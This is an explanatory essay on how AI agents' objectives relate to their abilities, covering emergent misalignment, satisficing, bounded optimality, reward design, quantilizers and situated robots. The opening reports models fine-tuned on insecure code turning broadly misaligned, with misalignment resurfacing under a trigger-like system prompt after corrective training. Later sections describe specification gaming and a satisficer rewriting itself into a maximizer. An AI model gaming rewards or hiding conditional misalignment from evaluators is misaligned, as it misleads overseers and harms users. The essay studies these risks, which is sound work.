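Researchers disagree about the cause. On one account, the model treats its training examples as evidence about who is writing. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the author is malicious, and that a malicious author leaves a security hole without mentioning it in 90 per cent of programs, compared with 1 per cent for an ordinary author. One program with such a hole raises the odds to 90 to 99, and a second raises them to about 82 to 1. The model then writes like a malicious author on every subject. If the user had requested the hole for a course, both kinds of author would supply it, so the odds would not change.

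In a rival account, which needs no inference about authors, training adjusts the network in whatever directions improve the narrow task, and some of those directions also affect unrelated behaviour. One version attributes this to superposition, in which a network stores so many features that they overlap and strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a broad change of character is an easier solution for the model than a narrow one.

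The teaching control favours the first account, since the code was the same and only the apparent reason for writing it differed. But a different request also changes what the network has to adjust, so the second account can also explain the result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traced the broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B to a set of directions that existed in the model before the harmful training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the question as open, because the evidence for each account comes from different models, data and training methods.

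Some critics argue that training on only narrow data is unrealistic and recommend mixing in ordinary examples. Developers might also hope to repair a model afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this by training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Misaligned answers to the standard questions fell almost to zero. But the model still gave a substantial share of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the researchers added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) that resembled the coding data. A developer who ran only the standard test would have concluded that the second round of training had undone the first.

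## Limited computation: satisficing and bounded optimality

Herbert Simon estimated in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that looking eight moves ahead for each player in the middle of a chess game means considering about 10²⁴ possible lines of play. At a billion lines a second, a machine would need about 32 million years to examine them all. The ideal agents described so far, from the textbook agent to AIXI, choose the action with the highest expected score, and their definitions ignore the computation needed to find it. No real agent can choose this way except in very simple settings.

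Researchers have revised the ideal in several ways to allow for limited time and computing power, and in each version the objective still comes from outside. But experiments with limited agents have shown that the best objective to give an agent can depend on its limits, so a designer can't always choose the agent's goal and its abilities separately.

### Stopping at good enough

In the procedure Simon later called satisficing, people set an aspiration level, examine options one at a time and take the first that reaches it. With a method of this kind, he cut the lines of play from 10²⁴ to fewer than 100 in each of two chess positions. He could do this because the player needs only a good move and can stop after finding one.

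Simon's other main example is a person selling a house, who has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and must accept the last offer if the first two were refused.

| Seller's rule | Average sale price |
|---|---|
| Take the first offer | $15,000 |
| Accept $15,000 or more | $16,333 |
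| Use the best acceptance price for each day | $16,667 |
| Hold out for $20,000 | $15,000 |

Simon showed that the best acceptance price on any day is the amount the seller can expect by waiting. An offer on the third day averages $15,000, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. Waiting for the second day is therefore worth $16,000 on average, so on the first day only an offer of $18,000 is high enough. To calculate these prices, the seller must know the odds of every later offer. A seller who accepts any offer of $15,000 or more doesn't need those odds, but gets $333 less on average.

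The seller who holds out for $20,000 has set the aspiration level too high. Simon suggested that aspiration levels fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when such options are easy to find. A more persistent person may keep the same level and look for new options instead.

Satisficing also works for values without a common scale. Someone comparing jobs can set one standard for salary and another for climate, then take the first job that meets both, without deciding how many dollars a sunny day is worth. Simon's rules for adjusting these standards depend on how easy it is to find options, not on whether a high salary is worth wanting. He observed that experience can change what people value, since nobody knows how much they like cheese until they have eaten some, but he left this out of his formal model.

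Recent work has turned satisficing into a learning rule. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing, which gives each action the value

(share of past trials) × (average reward − aspiration level)

Suppose an agent has tried action A 80 times and action B 20 times, and its aspiration level is 0.6. If both actions have averaged 0.5, A is worth 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.08 and B is worth −0.02, so the agent tries the less familiar B. If both have averaged 0.7, A is worth 0.08 and B is worth 0.02, so it stays with A. The same formula therefore makes the agent explore until it is satisfied. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* confirms that the agent never stops exploring if no action can reach the aspiration level, and also examines adjusting the level from experience, as Simon suggested.

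An agent can measure its progress more easily if it satisfices. It can't calculate its regret, the gap between what the best action would have earned and what it earned, because it doesn't know the best action's reward. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) replaces that reward with the aspiration level, the reward the agent treats as good enough, so the agent can calculate the shortfall itself.

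### When another minute of thought pays

Another way to decide when to stop is to compare the benefit of further thought with its cost. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should count the cost of deliberation when it maximizes expected utility. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed this into a method for AI programs. The value of a computation is

E[utility of the choice made after computing] − utility of the present choice − cost of the time

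Suppose a chess player thinks that move A wins 60 per cent of the time and move B 50 per cent. A minute spent analysing B has a one-in-four chance of showing that it really wins 80 per cent of the time, and will otherwise show that it wins 40 per cent. Only the first result would make the player switch to B, for a gain of 20 percentage points, so the expected gain from the analysis is 5 points. If using a minute of clock time lowers the player's chance of winning by 2 points, the analysis has a net gain of 3 points and the player should do it. In time trouble, when using a minute might lower that chance by 10 points, the player should play A immediately.

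In *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of Russell and Wefald's work, Liu (1999) advises avoiding computations that take more time than they are worth and those that can't change the decision. For example, if the minute of analysis could at most show that B wins 58 per cent of the time, the player would choose A regardless, so the analysis would be worthless even if it were very accurate.

People seem to follow this logic to some extent. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* used a chess engine and a large set of online games to compare how long players thought with how much thinking could help them. Players' thinking times reflected both the benefit of further thought and the disadvantage of using up the clock, and the link between thinking time and benefit varied with expertise.

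The formula measures the benefit of thinking only by the utility of the resulting choice. A parent who wants to let a child win at chess can use the same formula, with the child's chance of winning as the utility.

The difficulty with this method is that working out the value of a computation also takes time. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best computation is often harder than solving the original problem. Practical programs use approximations, such as a simple limit on how far to look ahead, with no guarantee that these are the best available.

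### The best program for a machine

In the same 1995 paper, Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard that some real agent can always meet. They stopped asking for the best action and asked for the best program that a given machine can run. A machine M has a set of programs L(M), and the bounded-optimal program is the one in that set which maximizes

V(program) = Σ p(E) × U(what happens when M runs the program in E)

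Here E is an environment the agent might face, p(E) is its probability and U is the utility of the resulting history. The program's running time needs no separate term because if the program runs for too long, the environment changes in the meantime and the history has a lower utility.

The move from actions to programs matters because a rule such as "always play the best chess move" may describe behaviour that no program on the machine can produce. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules, although nobody knows which. The designer can also spend months looking for a good program without slowing the thousands of quick decisions it will then make.

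Russell and Subramanian applied the idea to a machine that reads addresses and has to route each letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. In a related numerical example, three procedures recommend actions of different quality, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. A procedure that hasn't finished by then earns nothing. The table gives the expected value of running each one alone, on the original machine and on one twice as fast:

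| Procedure | Quality | Running time | Value | Value at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.21 | 0.455 |

On the original machine, the medium procedure is the best of the three. It finishes before the deadline half the time and its answer has a value of 0.5, so its expected value is 0.25. On the faster machine, the slow procedure is best. Running all three in order on the original machine and using the best answer available at the deadline also has an expected value of 0.25. The quick procedure's answer is ready after two seconds and the medium one's after seven, but the slow procedure never finishes before the deadline.

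A limit on computation can change behaviour considerably even when the objective stays the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium is to betray each other every time. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that nearly full cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players' memories are small enough compared with the number of rounds.

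Russell and Subramanian's utility function, like the textbook's performance measure, is "external to the agent and its environment". If the post office decides that misrouting a letter is worse than rejecting it, the quality figures change, and a different program may be optimal.

### Human thought on a budget

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, bring a similar idea to psychology, explaining human thought as the best use of limited computational resources. A mental shortcut that looks like a mistake may then be a good way to save effort. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes the formal versions of this approach as a trade-off between expected utility and costs such as the effort of deliberation:

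expected utility − λ × cost of thinking

where λ sets how much the cost matters. The approach is still in active use. For example, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, apply it to how people read.

Critics object that a researcher can choose the costs to fit almost any behaviour, so the resulting explanation explains very little. Suppose a shopper's first minute of comparing kettles is worth $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Stopping after two minutes is optimal if the shopper's time costs between $1 and $2 a minute, and stopping after one is optimal if it costs between $2 and $3.

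A theorist can answer this objection by setting the cost of thinking before making a prediction. If a shopper's kettle purchase suggests that a minute of thought costs them between $1 and $2, they should spend a third minute comparing laptops when that minute is worth $10, but not a second minute comparing pens when it is worth 10 cents. Doing the opposite would be evidence against the theory. The chess study is fairly strong evidence by this standard, because time spent on a move visibly reduces the time left on the clock, and an engine can estimate the benefit of thinking without relying on the players' own times. The objection still applies to models whose costs nobody has measured separately.

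Evolution may have given people such efficient methods, but finding the best ones may be too hard for evolution as well as for a person. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that a general version of evolution's problem is intractable, meaning that the work required grows too fast for any practical search. Evolution may still have found methods that are satisfactory by its standard without being the best, which would support Simon's account better than a claim of optimality.

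Resource-rational models also need someone to specify the goal of the thinking. In the kettle example, the benefits in dollars reflect what the shopper already wants from a kettle.

### When the best reward is not the real goal

If designers want an agent to do something, it seems natural to reward it for exactly that. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested whether this is the best choice. They separated the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness that its designers, or evolution, use to judge it. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

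r\* = the reward r that maximizes E[fitness of the agent's life when it learns from r]

The expectation covers a range of environments, and r\* can depend on how the agent learns.

In their first experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid with internal walls. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their positions varied between environments. Eating relieved the animal's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but the animal couldn't eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

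Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which set a reward for every combination of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1 | 0.5 |

This reward penalizes thirst while the animal is hungry, although thirst doesn't count towards fitness. Every reward that beat the best one based on fitness alone included such a penalty. Results were best when the reward was about 0.04 lower for being thirsty than for not being thirsty. Animals rewarded too much for avoiding thirst drank often and didn't eat enough.

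The penalty for thirst helps because the animal has limited time to learn. The learning method eventually finds the best policy for any reward, so an animal rewarded only for eating could in principle learn to fetch water first. But the animal gets that reward only when it eats, many steps after drinking. The penalty gives it useful feedback as soon as it drinks.

A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food appeared inside boxes, and the animal had to open a box and eat the food at once, before it escaped. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still encouraged the animal to open boxes during that time, and the animal was ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

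Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the idea to AI design and asked whether an agent's goals should be the same as its designer's. They simulated a bird that hunted for worms at the ends of three corridors. After it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

In one version, the bird could plan ahead without limit but couldn't see a worm unless it was in the same square. It also had no memory of which corridors it had just searched. Sorg and colleagues added a second part to its reward, a bonus for taking actions that it hadn't recently taken in the same place. They then searched for the best weights for the two parts and got these results:

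| Agent | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Limited agent, rewarded only for eating | 0.09 |
| Agent that moves at random | 60 |
| Limited agent, best combined reward | 745 |
| Agent that remembers where it has looked | 1,153 |

When the reward was the designer's own goal, the limited bird ate far less than a bird moving at random. The best combined reward weighted eating at 0.147 and the bonus for variety at 0.989. The bonus made the bird search the corridors systematically, which partly made up for its missing memory.

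In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The bonus helped most at intermediate limits. The bonus did nothing for a bird that couldn't plan at all or one that could plan the eight steps needed to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without limits never needs a goal different from its designer's. In a second paper, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, they proposed improving the reward while the agent is running.

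These results are evidence against treating an agent's goal and its abilities as separate parts. An engineer could change the thermostat's setpoint without changing the rest of the device, but the best reward for the bird depends on what the bird can see, remember and plan. If an engineer later gave the bird a better memory but left the reward alone, it might keep touring the corridors for variety when it could go straight to the next likely place for a worm.

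The agent's limits change which goal is useful to install in it. The results don't show that these limits restrict what a designer can want. The designer's goal stayed the same throughout the experiments, and the search for a reward would work just as well for a designer who wanted the bird to avoid worms. A limited agent can also pursue the designer's goal itself, as the bird rewarded only for eating did, though very badly. So an observer who found a bird that strongly preferred variety could not infer that its designer cared about variety, or that a more capable bird from the same designer would have the same preference.

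### Extreme ways to be satisfied

Satisficing has also attracted AI safety researchers, because a maximizer with a flawed objective may take extreme actions to raise its score, whereas a satisficer seems likely to stop once its score is good enough. The online essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that satisficing is less safe than it looks. In its example, an agent wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips. Buying a box of paperclips and turning the whole planet into paperclips both meet this target, so the agent's choice depends on which plan it considers first.

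The essay adds that an agent able to change its own program could reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer would get at least as high an expected total. A reader gave an example in which this is the only way to reach the target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, but gets 10 if she refuses them. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she first becomes a maximizer, she will refuse the 9 and can expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. An agent that could commit to a complete strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9 and get the same result without rewriting itself.

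Other readers objected that the essay measures satisfaction in the wrong way. An agent that only needs a high enough *expected* number of paperclips would accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is 10. If its utility instead stops rising at nine paperclips, it rejects that gamble and has no reason to prefer 10 paperclips to 9. Capping utility this way is a reasonable repair, but the agent is still a maximizer and may go to the same lengths as the bottle factory's agent to recount its paperclips.

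### Choosing at random from the top

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a quantilizer, which limits extreme actions more directly. It starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions of human demonstrators. It ranks these actions by its objective and picks at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the best tenth. At q = 1 it imitates the demonstrators, and as q approaches 0 it comes close to maximizing, though only among actions that the demonstrators might have taken.

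Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's main guarantee, which takes only a few lines to derive. Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything below the top fraction leaves actions with a total probability of q, so their probabilities have to be divided by q to add up to 1 again. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely:

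Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let h(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is never negative and which the objective may ignore completely. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of an action drawn from the trusted distribution. If such an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten thousand. A maximizer has no such limit, because it always takes the highest-scoring action, even if that action is disastrous.

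Taylor also proved that no other design can achieve a higher expected score under the same limit on how much it raises the probability of any action. *When to use quantilization* explains why a simpler compromise fails. An agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty for unusual actions will usually settle on a single action, and all the hidden harm may lie in that action.

The guarantee applies to one choice. If a disaster requires two particular actions in a row and an agent quantilizes each separately with q = 0.01, the disaster can be up to 10,000 times as likely. Carey's analysis avoids this by treating a complete policy as a single choice.

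The guarantee also fails if hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the trusted distribution. Suppose demonstrators choose each of two plans half the time, one with a hidden harm of 1,000 and the other with a hidden benefit of 1,000. The hidden effects average zero, so the demonstrators look safe. If the harmful plan scores higher on the objective, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always chooses it. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guaranteed minimum.

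Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game that allowed unlimited scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Agents trained to maximize these rewards exploited the flaws in all three tasks. The car stayed on a hill on the right, and the robot fell over.

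The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the designer's true measure in every task. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. It limits hidden harm but does not ensure an improvement, and the trained networks only approximated the distribution it describes.

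A quantilizer, like a satisficer, works with any objective. But its safety comes from the trusted distribution, which reflects human preferences that the objective omits. Demonstrators who never trap the pinball teach the agent not to trap it, even if the score includes no rule against it. If the demonstrators trap the ball in half their games and those games score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will trap it every time.

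## Situated action and robots without a represented goal

Satisficers and quantilizers are less extreme than maximizers, but they still use an objective to choose among actions. In the mid-1980s, several researchers began to argue that most intelligent behaviour doesn't arise this way, and that people and animals mostly respond to the situation in front of them. On this view, the order in their behaviour comes from the fit between their habits, their bodies and their surroundings. If the researchers are right, asking what the same intelligence would do with a different goal may make little sense, because it may have no separate goal to replace.

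### Layers instead of a plan

Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that most researchers then divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution. The sensing part built a model of the world, the planner worked out how to reach a goal in that model, and the last part carried out the plan. The roboticist Rodney Brooks divided the system by behaviour instead. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, described a wheeled robot with a ring of twelve sonar sensors and three layers of control:

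- Level 0 avoids contact. It treats each object the sonar detects as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance. If the total force is large enough, the robot moves in that direction. A separate module stops the robot when something is directly ahead.
- Level 1 wanders. It picks a new heading about every ten seconds and combines it with the forces from level 0, so that the robot steers around obstacles.
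- Level 2 explores. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, this layer looks for a corridor of free space and sends the robot along it.

Each layer consists of small modules that send one another messages along wires, with no shared memory or central controller. A higher layer takes over by suppression, replacing the usual input to a lower module with its own message for a set time. When level 1 sends a heading, for example, it blocks level 0's command to turn and move away. If level 1 sends nothing, level 0's commands get through again. The module that stops the robot keeps working whichever layer chose the direction.

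Suppose the robot stands between two walls, 1 metre from one and 2 metres from the other. In suitable units, the walls push with forces of 1 and 1/4, so level 0 moves the robot away from the nearer wall. At 1.5 metres from each, the forces cancel and level 0 does not move the robot. Nothing in level 0 represents this midpoint the way a number in a thermostat represents its target, although an observer might call the midpoint the robot's goal.

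In the laboratory, the robot under level 0 control found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through a doorway. With level 1 added, it set off in a random direction after a few seconds. With level 2, it usually headed for the most distant point in the room and got there even when people walked in front of it. Sometimes a sonar error placed the destination behind a wall, and the robot stopped where the pull of the destination roughly balanced the push of the wall. No module registered a failure, but one registered that the robot was idle and started the search for a new corridor.

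Brooks later drew a stronger conclusion from such robots, arguing in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation* that explicit representations should be removed altogether. Jordanous (2020) recounts this argument in a work of the same title. A robot that keeps sensing the world can use the world itself as its model, and Brooks held that the robot's purpose can be implicit in its layers. The 1986 robot fits this description only in part. Levels 0 and 1 store no goal, but level 2 stores a destination, as an angle and a distance, until the robot gets close to it. The sonar module also keeps a rough map of nearby obstacles, though nothing like a full model of the building.

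### A penguin that decides again at every moment

Agre and Chapman (1987) made a similar case with Pengi, a program that plays a video game. The player controls a penguin in a field of ice cubes, and bees try to kill it by stinging it or kicking cubes at it. The penguin can kill bees only by kicking cubes into them.

Pengi represents things by their role in what it is doing, such as "the-bee-I-am-attacking" or "the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking". A conventional program would instead name each bee, for example BEE-34, and track its position. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, called Pengi's method deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words such as "here" and "this". It lets Pengi treat any bee it is attacking in the same way, without a rule containing variables for different bees.

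When no cube is lined up with a bee, Pengi can attack in two kicks. It kicks one cube so that it slides into another and stops in line with the bee, then moves the penguin behind the cube it kicked and kicks it again. Pengi makes the second kick because it detects that the penguin, cube and bee are now lined up, and it would do the same if the cube had got there by chance. A planner would work out both kicks in advance and make the second because it was the next step. If another bee comes too close in the meantime, Pengi drops the attack and deals with that bee. Agre compared this to the General Problem Solver's method, except that Pengi acts in the game and then checks the game again, whereas the older program worked on descriptions.

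Agre, who co-wrote Pengi, judged it slightly better at the game than he was, which meant that it won from time to time. The circuit that chooses its actions has no memory, but its visual system does, because it keeps markers on a few important objects. *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) therefore rejects the common description of Pengi as merely reactive.

Chapman was answering Matthew Ginsberg, who had argued that a system without planning would need a stored response to every possible situation. Ginsberg said the number of situations grows too fast for this to work, and gave the example of stacking labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake". In a day, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that solves a harder version with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Its decision circuit has only 152 logic gates. Blockhead looks at the rightmost stack, finds a loose block with the same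 label as the bottom one, clears away anything on top of it, puts it in place and moves its marker up to the next label. It ignores nearly everything else. Chapman conceded that Pengi was specific to one game, didn't improve with practice and couldn't recognise some kinds of new situation.

### What the photocopier could not see

Critics of planning also studied people. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman examined a help system that Xerox had attached to a large photocopier. The system asked users about their originals and the copies they wanted, selected a plan for the job and displayed it one step at a time. It treated people who followed the instructions as following the plan.

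Suchman filmed first-time users of the machine, some in pairs so that they would explain to each other what they were doing. She arranged each transcript in four columns, which showed the user actions the machine could detect, the user actions it couldn't, what the machine displayed, and the designers' reason for displaying it.

Some exchanges went well. One pair found that their original was larger than standard paper and went back to select a reduction. The system always checked a procedure from its last step backwards until it found a condition that wasn't met. Since the document was already on the glass with the cover closed, the system skipped the instructions for putting it there. It did this without any record that this was the pair's second attempt.

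The same method failed when the users' situation differed in a way the sensors missed. Suppose someone puts a page on the glass the wrong way up and closes the cover. The machine detects the closed cover and displays the next instruction, which the user takes as confirmation that they have done everything right so far. Suchman called this kind of trouble a garden path, because people discover the mistake only later and may be unable to trace it. A false alarm is the opposite case, in which users think something has gone wrong when it hasn't.

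Suchman compared a plan to a map, which can omit most details because travellers can also look at the terrain. Similarly, one pair of users told to centre a page over the "registration guide" had to work out which line on the glass that was. People therefore use plans as resources for acting, but plans don't determine what they do.

Better sensors would have prevented some of the failures, so the study is stronger evidence about how people use instructions than about what a planning system can never do. It is even weaker evidence against goals, because the users wanted two-sided copies throughout and improvised only how to make them.

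### Earwigs, symbols and software

In "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?", a 1991 reply to Brooks, the philosopher David Kirsh accepted that sensing and reacting can accomplish a lot when the surroundings supply the right cues. Kirsh then listed activities for which the surroundings don't supply them, including taking precautions against dangers that can't yet be perceived, predicting what others will do, and following a recipe for the first time. Someone who packs a raincoat on a sunny morning, for example, is preparing for rain they can't yet sense. Such activities require some internal representation of what is absent, though not necessarily a complete model of the world.

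In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni objected to a different part of Brooks's programme, the use of mobile robots as the foundation of AI research. Etzioni argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that an operating system or a database is also a real environment for an agent to work in.

In 1993, the journal *Cognitive Science* devoted an issue to the dispute. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued that the new systems were symbol systems. They defined a symbol as a pattern that denotes something. A signal in Pengi that stands for the bee it is attacking meets that definition, as do the signals inside Brooks's robots. Brooks himself had cited Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* in 1986 for the first principle he listed, that complex behaviour may merely reflect a complex environment.

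James Greeno and Joyce Moore answered that this definition of a symbol was too broad, because an agent can respond to its surroundings without interpreting anything as standing for them. Agre objected that Vera and Simon sorted everything into what is inside the head and what is outside, whereas the critics had wanted to study how the two interact. Suchman replied that she had never denied that plans exist. In her account, situated action produces plans as well as using them.

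Vera and Simon were probably right that Pengi uses symbols, as they define the term. But this doesn't show that Pengi represents an objective, because it has a signal that denotes a bee and none that denotes winning.

### A goal that exists only at the designer's desk

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling shared much of the critics' dislike of slow planning. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) argued that a robot that follows a plan without checking its effects is unsuited to an unpredictable environment. But both still wanted designers to state goals explicitly. In their approach, a designer writes down a goal and rules for reducing it to simpler goals, and a compiler turns these into a circuit that links sensor readings to actions.

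Suppose a delivery robot should keep its battery charged and, when that is taken care of, get to the office. A designer might supply rules from which a compiler produces this circuit:

| If the sensors show | Then |
|---|---|
| Battery below 20 per cent | Head for the charger |
| Battery fine, robot in a room | Go to the door |
| Battery fine, robot in the corridor | Turn towards the office |

The finished robot does no planning and contains no statement that its goal is to reach the office. The designer stated that goal in the last line of the program that produced the robot. To make the goal the kitchen instead, the designer only needs to change that line and compile again.

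Even when a machine stores no goal, someone may have chosen one for it. Brooks decided that level 0 should avoid contact, and Agre and Chapman decided that Pengi should attack bees. One could also describe either machine afterward as maximizing something, but that description need not match anything the designers wrote.

### How much one can exchange

A better argument for the critics is that it is hard to change what such a system does. Adding a minus sign reverses a utility function, but Pengi has no such function. To protect the bees, Pengi would need new rules for almost every situation, although it could still use the visual routine that predicts where a sliding cube will stop.

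Brooks's robot is easier to reverse. If level 0 treated objects as pulling instead of pushing, the robot would follow people instead of fleeing them. It would approach the nearest object, and the module that halts it would stop it just short of a collision. Changing the sign could not make it look for the coldest room, because it has no thermometer. Blockhead is easier still to redirect, because the stack it copies is in front of it. Someone who wants a word other than "fruitcake" can build a different stack without changing the circuit.

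An agent's surroundings also limit the choice. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) studied how the conventions that agents maintain around them simplify what they have to compute. A cook who always hangs the pans over the stove can reach for one without searching, but loses much of that advantage in a stranger's kitchen or when the aim is to repair a bicycle.

These cases support a limited version of the critique. A system built closely around one body, place and task can have skills of little use for other objectives, and its designer may have to rebuild most of it to change what it pursues. The cases don't show that every competent system is like this, or that a designer starting from scratch has less choice about what to build.

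### Robots that take instructions

Chapman (1990) had already begun to make situated skill less dependent on a fixed task. Pengi's successor, Sonja, played a video game while a person gave it advice. It interpreted each instruction according to the current situation and rejected those that made no sense there.

In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its learned robot policy, π0.5, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Given an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", the model first writes a short subtask in words, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the movements. The instruction omits nearly everything about where the plates are and how to grip them, which is how Suchman thought plans work. But it does represent a goal, and as with other goal-conditioned policies, a person can change the goal by giving the same network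 a new instruction.

Skill is also less tied to one body than Brooks's robots suggested. Google DeepMind reported the same year that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could control a humanoid robot in tasks that the model's training data had included only for a pair of table-mounted arms. The model had been trained on data from both robots, so this is evidence only of transfer between robots it had been trained on.

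The instructions a robot can follow still depend on its training. A robot that has learned to load a dishwasher can't rewire it on request. Even a familiar instruction may affect the robot's behavior less than it seems to. *LIBERO-Plus*, a 2025 study of robot policies in simulation, found that rewording the instructions made little difference to how well the policies performed. Further tests indicated that the policies tended to ignore the instructions entirely, rather than coping well with different wordings. If a drawer in the training scenes always comes with the task of opening it, a policy can succeed by recognizing the drawer, much as the CoinRun agent succeeded by running to the right. To find out whether the instruction sets the robot's goal, a tester has to keep the scene the same and ask for a different task.

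## When calling a system a maximizer says something

An observer could describe Pengi as maximizing some reward, but also a rock as maximizing the time it lies still. A description that fits everything gives no information, so researchers have looked for conditions under which calling a system a maximizer helps predict what it will do.

### A reward for every twitch

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows that it is easy to find a reward function that a policy maximizes if the policy always performs the same action in the same state. The function gives +1 for the action the policy performs in each state and −1 for any other action, so the policy earns the highest possible reward.

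Suppose a device can twitch or stay still once a second. Its builder chose when it would twitch by tossing coins, then wired in the results. In the first ten seconds, it twitches at seconds 2, 3 and 7. If the state includes the time, we can define a reward of +1 for each second in which the device follows this pattern and −1 for each second in which it doesn't. The device earns 10, and any other behavior would earn less. It is therefore a perfect maximizer of this reward, although the builder wanted nothing from the twitches. A device that tosses a new coin every second is also a maximizer, because any behavior maximizes a reward that is always 0.

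The first reward repeats the schedule. Writing down that reward requires already knowing every twitch, so it doesn't help predict what the device will do at second 11.

### Three readings of one choice

Even when someone clearly has a goal, their behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a chooser into a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the chooser's skill, biases and mistakes, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

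Suppose a host offers a guest tea or coffee, and the guest takes tea. At least three readings fit:

| Reading | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent tea lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| Incompetent coffee lover | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are |

Watching the guest for longer doesn't help, because the host could construct the same three readings from a complete record of what the guest would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The choice matters if the host wants to be helpful, since the second reading implies that the guest would be happier with coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem that applies to a helper who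 knows nothing about the reward. It implies that whatever the helper does, under some possible reward the result falls short of the best by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists usually reject strange hypotheses like the second reading because simpler ones fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't rule out the second reading. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did. The second reading differs from the first by only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so the two are almost equally simple in any reasonable programming language. Readings like the third are close to the simplest of all.

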